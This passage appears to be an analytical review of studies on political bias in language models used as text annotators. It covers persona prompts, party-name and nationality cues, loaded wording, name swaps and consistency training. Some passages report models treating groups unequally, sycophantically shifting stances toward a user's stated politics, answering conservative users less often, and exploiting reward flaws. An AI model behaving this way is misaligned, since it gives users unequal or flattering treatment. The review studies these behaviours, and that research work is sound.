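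A model can have similar AUCs for two groups and still label posts about them very differently. With no persona, Gemma 27B ranked posts about LGBTQ+ people and posts about Christians about equally well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But it flagged two-thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and missed 40% of the attacks on Christians, because it was much more likely to answer "hate" when a post was about LGBTQ+ people.

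The posts may account for part of this. Attacks on one group may be more explicit than attacks on another, and annotators may have labelled some groups' posts less consistently. Swapping the target group in otherwise identical posts would rule out these explanations.

### How Civelli and colleagues chose extreme personas

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger persona experiment that does break down its results by political target. The experiment covered three text models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B) and three models that also accept images. All six are older than the Qwen 3 models.

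Their personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people. Each model answered the Political Compass Test once as each of these people, which gave every persona an economic position $x$ and a social position $y$. The researchers then scored the personas in each quadrant:

$$S = 0.6\,\hat{E} + 0.4\,(1-\hat{A})$$

$E$ is the persona's distance from the centre of the compass, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and $A$ is its distance from the diagonal through the middle of the quadrant. The hats mean that each is divided by its largest value in that quadrant. Personas score high when they are far from the centre and about equally extreme on both axes.

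For example, suppose the largest values in the authoritarian-right quadrant are 10 for $E$ and 5 for $A$. A persona at (5, 5) is 7.1 from the centre and on the diagonal, so it scores 0.82. A persona at (8, 2) is further from the centre, at 8.2, but scores only 0.56 because it is 4.2 from the diagonal. The researchers kept the 100 highest scorers in each quadrant. For the test on political targets, they took the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

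Most of the published example personas don't name an ideology. The libertarian-left examples include a socialist advocate and a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. A persona counts as left or right based on how the model answered the questionnaire in that role. Each model therefore has its own set of 400 personas, so a difference between two models may partly reflect different personas.

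The prompt told the model to take on the persona's likely values and biases and to decide whether the persona would consider the text hate speech, so a model that changed its labels was following instructions. The results show how a model portrays people on the left and right. They are weaker evidence of how a role in the prompt affects labels when the question is meant to have the same answer for everyone.

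### Similar accuracy, different posts flagged

Civelli and colleagues first used 10,000 posts from the same collection as Debevc and colleagues. Averaged over all personas, adding a persona raised the accuracy of the three text models by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On memes, it lowered accuracy by about a point or less for two of the image models, but the smallest Qwen image model dropped from 63.8% to 57.3%. Under every group of personas, that model found fewer than one in ten hateful memes.

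Accuracy was stable partly because additional correct flags offset additional false alarms. Under authoritarian-right personas, Llama 70B flagged 31.5% of the posts, with a recall of 0.738 and a precision of 0.511. Under libertarian-left personas, it flagged 36.7%, with a recall of 0.835 and a precision of 0.495. These figures imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 posts were hateful and that the libertarian-left personas added about 520 flags, of which roughly 210 were correct and 310 were false alarms. Recall rose by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only one, from 78.9% to 77.9%.

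Libertarian-left personas had the highest recall in five of the six models and the second-highest in the other. This looks like a threshold shift, but without AUCs for each persona group, we can't rule out a change in how the models rank texts.

The researchers also measured how often pairs of personas gave the same label, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which two personas agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags posts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The next table compares pairs with similar politics and pairs with different politics, using the four quadrants for general posts and the economic left and right for political attacks.

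| Model | General posts, same quadrant | General posts, different quadrants | Political attacks, same side | Political attacks, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

Personas agreed more with their own side in every case, and the gap was much larger for attacks on political groups. The reported p-values are all below 0.001, but they probably overstate the certainty because the pairs of personas are far from independent. The 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, and each persona appears in 399 of them.

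Much of the disagreement between personas has nothing to do with left and right. On political attacks, two Llama 70B personas from the same side disagreed on the labels for about 21% of posts, compared with 30% for two personas from opposite sides.

### Attacks on seven political groups

For the political test, Civelli and colleagues used 688 Reddit posts from the Contextual Abuse Dataset. Each post attacks one of seven political groups. The gold labels mark every post as hateful, so the share that a model flags is its recall.

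The researchers compared left and right personas with an odds ratio. Under left personas, Llama 70B flagged 55.5% of the attacks on Republicans, so the odds of a flag were 0.555/0.445, or 1.25. Under right personas, it flagged 68.0%, so the odds were 0.680/0.320, or 2.13. Dividing 1.25 by 2.13 gives an odds ratio of 0.59. A ratio below 1 means the model flagged these attacks less often under left personas. For attacks on liberals, the rates were 69.6% under left personas and 51.0% under right personas, and the odds ratio was 2.19.

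Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than the underlying rates do. Left personas led to 82% as many flags (55.5% versus 68.0%), although the odds ratio is 0.59.

| Target of the attack | Odds ratio, Llama 8B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Flagged by Llama 70B, left personas | Flagged by Llama 70B, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 69.6% | 51.0% |
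| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| All posts | 2.02 | 1.45 | 1.65 | 62.8% | 50.5% |

Left personas make Llama 70B flag more posts in total, as the last row shows, but fewer attacks on all three right-wing groups. The total doesn't reflect this decrease because most of the posts attack the left, which also means that the results for right-wing targets depend on fewer posts.

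The test set also contains no harmless posts, so it cannot measure false alarms. A persona that flagged every mention of Republicans would get a perfect score. The published comparison has no base condition for these posts, so it shows that left and right personas differ, but not whether either stays close to the model's usual behaviour.

### General strictness and own-side protection

A persona could produce such differences in two ways. It could shift the model's general threshold for hate speech, making it stricter or more lenient about every attack. Or it could make the model stricter about attacks on the persona's own side and more lenient about attacks on the other side, which Civelli and colleagues call "defensive bias".

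The direction of the odds ratios helps to tell them apart. If a persona only changed the cutoff for "hate", it would raise the flag rate for all targets or lower it for all of them. Llama 8B's results are consistent with this, since all seven of its ratios are above 1. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B have ratios above 1 for the four left-wing targets and below 1 for the three right-wing ones, which a change in cutoff alone could not produce.

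The table below uses the geometric means of each model's odds ratios for left-wing targets and for right-wing targets to separate the two components. The square root of the product of the two means measures the general shift toward flagging under left personas. The left-wing mean divided by the right-wing mean measures own-side protection, with 1 meaning none.

| Model | Mean ratio, left-wing targets | Mean ratio, right-wing targets | General shift | Own-side protection |
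|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.09 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 1.24 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.62 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 2.12 |
| Llama 70B | 2.02 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 3.29 |

In Llama 8B, left-wing personas mainly increase the rate at which content is flagged as hate speech, whichever group it targets. There may also be a small extra increase for content that targets groups on the persona's own side. In the two larger models, the general increase nearly disappears, and the main effect is that personas flag more content that targets their own side.

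A second experiment found a general shift in labels for identity groups. Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024) built SUBDATA, a software library that combines ten hate-speech datasets under one list of target groups. To demonstrate it, they drew 2,500 statements about each of ten groups and had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters label all 25,000 under 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing personas. They expected left-wing personas to flag more attacks on minorities and right-wing personas to be more protective of majority groups.

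The results supported the first prediction but not the second. All three models flagged more statements under left personas than under right ones for all ten target groups, including Christians, men and white people. For example, Mistral 7B flagged 52.3% of the statements about white people under left personas and 44.0% under right ones. Its left-versus-right odds ratios were somewhat higher for Asian people (1.48) and Jews (1.45) than for men (1.28) and Christians (1.26), so the size of the shift may also depend slightly on the target group.

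Newer models show a similar difference in strictness. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, had GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B sort 500 social media posts into normal, offensive and hateful. All three models overstated how severe the posts were, with or without a persona. A right-wing persona brought GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium clearly closer to the gold labels than a left-wing one did. This doesn't mean the right-wing persona is better at judging posts, because any persona that makes an over-flagging model flag less will tend to improve its score.

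### Model size or model family

The main evidence that own-side protection increases with model size comes from two Llama models of the same generation. It rises from 1.24 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 3.29 in the 70-billion one. Qwen 32B falls between them in both size and effect, but it comes from another family, so it can't confirm the trend. Bernardelle and colleagues also suggest size as the reason their small models showed only a broad shift. A small model may link a left-wing persona to objecting to hate speech without linking it to the groups that persona would defend.

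The strength of the general shift also varies by model family. Among models of nearly the same size in the SUBDATA experiment, Mistral 7B had an overall odds ratio of 1.36, while Llama 8B and Qwen 7B both had 1.07. The share of statements flagged also differed far more between models than between personas within any one model. Averaged over left and right personas, Llama flagged 49% of the statements and Qwen 20%.

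Yang and colleagues' results suggest that model size doesn't fully explain how closely models follow political roles. They measured agreement among political personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B. If larger models always followed political roles more closely, GPT-OSS-120B should have had the lower agreement, because it has almost four times as many parameters. Its training may have made it less responsive to roles in this task. However, the posts were not attacks on political groups, so the experiment can't rule out that GPT-OSS-120B's personas would protect their own side.

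The choice of personas is another possible cause. Civelli and colleagues picked the most extreme personas separately for each model, and larger models usually spread further across the political compass when assigned personas. "Left" and "right" may therefore be further apart for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B. A cleaner test would use the same personas for several sizes of one model family and include attacks on both political sides. The evidence so far supports the claim that some larger models protect the persona's own side, but it does not establish whether size is the cause.

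### Reasons to doubt that the effect is large or political

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, an earlier paper by three of the 2025 study's four researchers, concluded that political position had very little influence, which is nearly the opposite of the later finding. In its experiment, Idefics3, an 8-billion-parameter image model, classified memes under 60 extreme personas. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.863 between personas in the same quadrant and 0.851 between personas in different quadrants.

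The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The later study tested the same model on memes and again found a small gap, 0.863 against 0.843. The large effects came from bigger text models and from attacks on political groups, which the first study didn't test. Even in the first study, the gap was larger when the researchers explicitly labelled 40 personas as left- or right-wing and used a broader set of tweets with images. Kappa was 0.859 among right-wing personas, 0.849 among left-wing personas and 0.807 between the two groups.

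Another objection is that human annotators' demographics, attitudes and habits explain little of how they label text. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets on subjective tasks such as rating toxicity or politeness. These factors explained at most about 11% of the variance in annotators' labels, compared with 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. Persona prompts also brought only modest gains when models predicted individual annotators' labels.

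A politically important difference can explain only a small share of the variance in labels. With equal numbers of left and right personas, Llama 70B's gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two sides on attacks on Republicans explains only about 1.7% of the variance, because most of it comes from the posts and from differences between personas on the same side. For attacks on liberals, the gap explains about 3.6%. Hu and Collier's findings are better evidence on whether the personas are realistic. If politics and background explain so little of how people label posts, a model that changes many labels for a persona may be exaggerating how differently real people on that side would judge them.

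Nonpolitical personas can change labels even more. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire with limited scientific support. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 63% of about 20,600 tweets differently under ENFP than under ESFP, two types that differ in only one of the test's four dimensions. Annotators had marked all of these tweets as either hateful or merely offensive. Under ESFP, the model favoured "yes, this is hate speech" for every tweet, so the 63% are the tweets it did not flag under ENFP. Other pairs of types produced different labels for as little as 8% of the tweets.

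These effects don't closely match human behaviour either. When Yuan and colleagues surveyed 293 people about 20 tweets, the personality types that marked the most tweets as hate speech were all "feeling" types. The models instead tended to give "yes" higher scores when assigned "thinking" types.

A changed label under a political persona is therefore weak evidence that politics caused the change, since almost any description of a person might have done the same. Two results are harder to explain as a general sensitivity to personas. Yang and colleagues compared political personas with personas defined by age, gender, race, religion, education or loneliness, and found the least agreement on labels among the political ones in all three models, although education tied with politics in Qwen3-32B. General sensitivity also doesn't explain why, under left personas, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B became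 stricter about attacks on the left and more lenient about attacks on the right. Running nonpolitical personas on the same 688 posts would show how much of the remaining variation is political, but none of these studies did so.

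## Experiments that add a party name, a source or loaded wording

A persona prompt tells a model to take on a political role, but prompts without a persona can also contain political information. A manifesto sentence may come with the name of the party that wrote it, and a post may come with details about its author. The person writing the prompt may say "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants", or mention their own politics. Researchers test these effects by giving a model the same item several times and changing only the name or the wording.

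### Party names on Austrian manifesto statements

The main experiment with party cues copies an earlier one on people. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) asked ten coders whether each of 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos took a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. The researchers removed the real party names and randomly gave each statement one of four party names or none. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and another might read the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

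The coders rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under that of the Freedom Party, which is on the far right. The names of the two centrist parties, the Social Democrats and the People's Party, had no measurable effect. (The paper's abstract gives the Freedom Party result the other way round, but a later reanalysis of the same data supports the direction given here.)

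Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) did that reanalysis in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, and also gave the statements and the coders' instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. All four models are now old. Each model labelled all 200 statements in all five versions, which was possible because each prompt starts a new session. A person who has seen a statement once can't label it afresh under another party's name. The researchers repeated the labelling ten times and used the most frequent label.

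The table shows how each party name changed the models' labels, in percentage points, compared with the same statements without a name. The People's Party row and the Freedom Party's neutral figure are calculated from the published results.

| Party name | Position | Effect on human coders | Models: positive | Models: neutral | Models: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Left | More positive | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
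| Social Democrats | Centre-left | None found | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party | Centre-right | None found | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Freedom Party | Far right | More negative | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that centrist party names affected the models' labels but not the human coders' labels. The evidence is good for the Social Democrats but weaker for the People's Party, where the effect is only about two points and is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for differences between statements.

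These averages understate the effect on unclear statements. The 2024 preprint also estimates the effect for a single statement in the middle of the scale, which the models would label neutral about 77% of the time without a party name. It estimates that adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 45.6 points for the models and 22 points for the human coders. The 13.9 figure is much lower because it covers all 200 statements, including many whose wording leaves little room for a party name to matter. The journal version of the study leaves out the 45.6-point estimate.

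That version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), also tests whether telling the models not to take the party into account removes the effect. The party names still changed the labels by about as much as before. Telling the models to answer as an "average citizen" or a "citizen with low information" slightly increased the effect. Deleting the party's name from the text would be a better way to get labels that don't depend on it.

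The journal version tests the same four models, so we can't tell from it how strongly a party name affects current ones. Evidence from newer models comes from related experiments. In one, described in a 2025 working paper by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas and cited in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models classified hypothetical violent incidents as terrorism more readily if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing. A political motive may be relevant to whether an attack is terrorism, but that doesn't explain why a right-wing motive should count for more than a left-wing one.

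### Whether using the party name is a mistake

The main objection to calling these shifts bias is that a party name is real information. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This probably means helping immigrants if the Greens say it and keeping them out if the Freedom Party does, so a reader who ignored the speaker would understand the sentence less well.

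Bayes' rule shows how far this defence goes. Suppose that a statement is either positive (+) or negative (−) toward immigration, and that the parties word each kind of statement in the same way. Then:

$$\frac{P(+\mid \text{text, party})}{P(-\mid \text{text, party})}=\frac{P(+\mid \text{party})}{P(-\mid \text{party})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid +)}{P(\text{text}\mid -)}$$

The first fraction on the right is what the reader expects from the party, and the second is the evidence in the wording. For example, suppose that nine in ten of the Greens' statements on immigration are positive, compared with one in ten of the Freedom Party's (these numbers are invented). If supporters and opponents of immigration are equally likely to write a vague sentence, the second fraction is 1, and the sentence has a 90% chance of being positive if it came from the Greens and a 10% chance if it came from the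 Freedom Party. If supporters are 1,000 times as likely as opponents to write a clearer sentence, its chance of being positive is above 99% for both parties. With sound inference, changing the party therefore shifts the probability by 80 percentage points for the vague sentence and by less than one point for the clear one.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The statements that the models labelled neutral without a party name were the most likely to change when a name was added. The effect also depended on the topic. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, and found no consistent difference between the parties. If the models treated anything from the Freedom Party as negative, the effect should have appeared in these statements too.

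Other results are harder to defend. On the less divisive statements, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more negative labels when any party was named, and GPT-4o gave fewer. Neither change can reflect knowledge of a particular party's views. With the Freedom Party's name on immigration statements, the OpenAI models were more likely than the human coders to change positive labels they had given without a name to neutral. The party name also kept affecting the models' labels after the researchers told them to ignore it. This is a problem for anyone who needs labels based on the text alone, even if the party is good evidence.

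Whether the inference is appropriate also depends on what the label is meant to measure. For topic-level sentiment, the right label for a vague sentence is "neutral or unclear", whoever wrote it. If the label is meant to capture what the author meant, the party's name can help.

But labels that rely on the party's name are a poor way to measure the parties' positions, because they partly repeat what the model already associated with each party. If the Freedom Party softened its position and wrote vaguer sentences, a model that saw the party's name might keep labelling them negative, and the researcher would miss the change. The 200 statements come from manifestos published between 1986 and 2013, which is long enough for a party's position to change. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* makes a similar point about people, that an inference can be accurate for a group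 on average and still be wrong about an individual.

To tell sound inference from bias, a researcher would first have several people label each statement without a party name. These people would need separate options for "neutral" and "unclear", which the original coders did not have. One statement in the Austrian data says that the right to asylum is distinct from regular immigration. The models and the human coders agreed that it was neutral, and adding a party name gives no good reason to change that label. But a party name might clarify what a vague statement means, which could justify a different label.

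The researcher would then add each party name and calculate flip rates separately for the clear and unclear statements. A model making sound inferences should change almost none of its labels for the clear statements, including the clearly neutral ones, so frequent flips among these would be evidence of bias.

For the unclear statements, the researcher also needs to know what the author meant. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed references to neighbouring sentences, but another group of coders could read each statement in its original passage, without the party's name. If adding the real party's name brings the model's labels closer to these coders' labels, the model is using the name as good evidence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers compare label changes by the original label, but they don't make this comparison.

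### Statements attributed to people of different nationalities

Nationality can act as a source cue in the same way as a party name. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements, 50 per model on each of 24 political, social and health topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral.

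The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

Average agreement was above 90% when the statements were given without a source. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, from a Chinese company, had the largest overall drop, 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

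Individual ratings can change much more than the average. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. If other statements' scores fell by the same amount, fewer than a third of the statements could account for the whole 24-point average drop.

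The effect also occurs with American sources. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of publicly funded universal healthcare was 95% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. There was no visible anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics.

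Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. General hostility to Chinese people wouldn't explain the Gaza result or the American healthcare example. But this explanation rests partly on what the models wrote about their own ratings, which may not show what caused the ratings.

The defence that the model is making a sound inference is much weaker here than for party names. The statement on Taiwan is clear without knowing the author's nationality. Nationality might make it surprising that a particular person holds the view, but it doesn't affect whether the view is right. When asked to rate agreement with the statement, the model apparently rated how well the statement fits its author.

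This mismatch also lowers scores in a different way from a party name, which pulls the reading of a vague statement toward the party's usual position. In Germani and Spitale's examples, the statement is too clear to reinterpret, and the model gives it a low score because it departs from the expected position.

Attributing statements to another language model had much less effect. Compared with no source, it lowered agreement by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.3 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Mentioning "a person" also shifted the scores slightly, so naming a machine as the source can explain only part of these small changes.

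The design detects drops in agreement better than increases. Models wrote all the statements, and the average rating was already close to the maximum, so a favourable source had little room to raise it. Testing statements that the models rate near 50% would show whether some nationalities also raise scores.

### Loaded wording and users who state their politics

A question's wording can also suggest a political side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, and three of the ten also scored the free-text answers.

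Every model moved toward the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed-model average is a poor guide to individual models because most of the reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. On the multiple-choice questions, it reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

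The researchers also tested questions with a built-in political assumption. For example, one version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services and another economic growth. The average gap was larger, at 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret because the two versions make different claims and a model may agree with both. Contested terms aren't perfect synonyms either, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, but swapping them changes much less of the question.

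The effect of the terms varied widely by topic. It was largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28), the topic on which Austrian party names had a clear effect. The two experiments used different models and countries, but the contrast suggests that a topic sensitive to one kind of political framing may not be sensitive to another.

In a third experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the questions unchanged and added a short biography of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and failed to answer more often for conservative users. The researchers left it out of this comparison, but answering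 one group less often is also a difference in treatment.

A user's stated political identity and stated opinion can affect the same model very differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested the two separately in 13 models. The models commented on short news items for users who gave a description of their political group, an opinion on the issue, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

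| Model | Gap between right- and left-leaning groups | Gap between right- and left-leaning opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinion the user had expressed. Across all 13 models, those that responded most to a group tended to respond least to an opinion (a correlation of −0.76). In some cases the group outweighed the opinion. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved about seven points to the right. If this shift reflects an estimate of the user's views, the estimate gave the group too much weight relative to the user's own words. The sizes of these shifts are approximate, because the judges agreed less with one another when a user gave both a group and an opinion.

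All of these results concern the stance a model expresses. They aren't classification errors, because a model's opinion on gun control, for example, has no gold label. A model might change its opinion to suit a republican user and still correctly label "abolish the monarchy" as negative toward the monarchy. Models lost accuracy under political personas on the 30 debate topics, which suggests that opinions can affect labels, but these experiments don't test whether a user's politics or vocabulary affects them.

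A researcher could test both with a classification prompt by keeping the text and the question fixed and adding a sentence about the user's politics. The correct label would stay the same, and a change in the model's label could be a sound inference only if the user had also written the text.

Whether a changed label is an error depends on where the loaded wording appears. If the instruction asks for sentiment toward "illegal immigrants" in one version and "undocumented migrants" in the other, the target group is essentially the same, so the label should stay the same. If the loaded words are in the text being labeled, the label may rightly change, so people need to label both versions to determine whether the model made an error.

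### Training models to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to reduce political asymmetry through further training. Their method, Political Consistency Training, aims to make a model write similarly about matching left- and right-wing subjects. They measured the asymmetry with 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They gave a model the same request about both subjects in a pair, such as to criticise each one.

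GPT-5.5, also one of the tested models, then scored the answers in two ways. "Sentiment consistency" compares the tone and framing of the two answers, including whether one has more caveats or moralising. "Helpfulness consistency" averages how directly and fully each answer does what the user asked. Despite its name, it doesn't compare the two sides, so a low score could mean that a model is equally unhelpful to both.

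The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for the better ones. For each topic used to train tone and framing, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge model placed each new answer on a scale between the two, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. The researchers multiplied this reward by a second reward for helpfulness, so that even a balanced answer received little or nothing if it was evasive. On a separate set of prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness.

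The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with about 1,000 prompts in total. The table compares it with some of the other models they tested.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The training clearly reduced the asymmetry between paired answers, but much of it remained. On a separate set of paired requests with different wording, a measure of whether the model helped both sides equally rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone were less successful. Anthropic's published system prompt for political even-handedness made Claude models more consistent in tone but reduced their helpfulness score by about as much.

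One weakness is that the method defines "balanced" as the midpoint between the generated left- and right-leaning answers. If one is more extreme than the other, the midpoint will favour a side, and the trained model will learn that lean. The researchers checked the generated answers but did not test the method with examples written and labelled by people.

Their main tests also don't include text classification. A model that criticises socialism and capitalism in the same tone may still label a statement differently when the Freedom Party's name is attached. The same training idea could be applied to labels by rewarding the model for giving the same answer with and without a party name. It would need a second reward for matching the gold label, because a classifier that called every statement neutral would earn the full reward for consistency. If the goal is to recover what the author meant,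 the training would also need to exclude unclear statements, because the party's name may be a good reason to label those differently.

Consistency training may also have side effects. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Phan and colleagues suggest a version of their method could reduce sycophancy, but they tested only single exchanges and point out that a user's politics may emerge over a longer conversation. A classifier trained to ignore party names would therefore need a separate test with users who state their politics.

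## Experiments that swap the politician or the side being judged

Name-swap experiments change the person a sentence is about, for example from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and keep the rest of the wording fixed. They differ from the experiments with party names and nationalities, which changed who was speaking.

### 1,319 names in the same 450 sentences

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from a collection of European news text. The sentences had known sentiment toward a named person and were evenly split between positive, neutral and negative. Seven models labeled the results in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels. The models, all now old, were Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 72B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and GPT-4o-mini.

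A new name can make a sentence false or ungrammatical, so the researchers first checked whether each sentence would work for other politicians. They rejected sentences that mentioned a unique role or event, such as being director of the IMF or Angela Merkel's coalition talks with a German party. They also rejected sentences that tied the target too closely to someone else, such as one that used "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. They then wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence ("his speech", "her speech"). Professional translators produced the French and Spanish versions, and native speakers checked the machine translations into Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

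Some sentences that passed this check still don't suit every name. One warns that José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the president of Uzbekistan will damage the EU's reputation. The warning makes sense for Barroso, who led the European Commission, but not for most politicians outside Europe. In another, someone recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, which becomes absurd when a living politician replaces Mussolini. A model might change its label for such a sentence because the new version is strange.

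The prompt is another possible source of error. It included nine labeled examples, and one of the three negative ones was about Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, who was also among the politicians tested. That example could have lowered her score. Even with the examples, four models tested on the original sentences had F1 scores ranging from 0.53 to 0.74. Many of the sentences were evidently hard to label, so a politician's name could influence the label.

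### Measuring inconsistency with entropy

Elbouanani and colleagues measure how much the labels for a sentence vary across names with entropy, which is zero when all the labels are the same and rises as they become more evenly mixed. If $p_k$ is the share of names that get label $k$, the entropy of the sentence's labels is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose that a sentence is labelled negative for 80% of the names, neutral for 15% and positive for 5%. (These numbers are invented.) With 1,319 names, that is about 1,055 negative labels, 198 neutral and 66 positive. The entropy is:

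$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.15\log_2\frac{1}{0.15} + 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.26 + 0.41 + 0.22 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

A consistent classifier would give all 1,319 names the same label and score zero. The maximum for three labels is 1.58 bits, reached when each label goes to a third of the names. In the example, two names picked at random would get different labels about a third of the time.

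The inconsistency score for a model in one language is the average entropy over all 450 sentences. It was above zero for every combination of model and language. The score doesn't show which politicians a model favors. The example would have an entropy of 0.88 bits whether the 66 positive labels all went to left-wing politicians or to politicians of every kind. A classifier that gave every name the same wrong label would score zero. Finding a political pattern requires separately comparing the labels that different groups of politicians receive.

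### Which politicians get better or worse labels

For that comparison, Elbouanani and colleagues sorted the politicians by their party's position, from far left to far right, with an extra category for broad "big tent" parties. On average, the models gave more favourable labels to left, centre-left and centrist politicians than to right and far-right ones.

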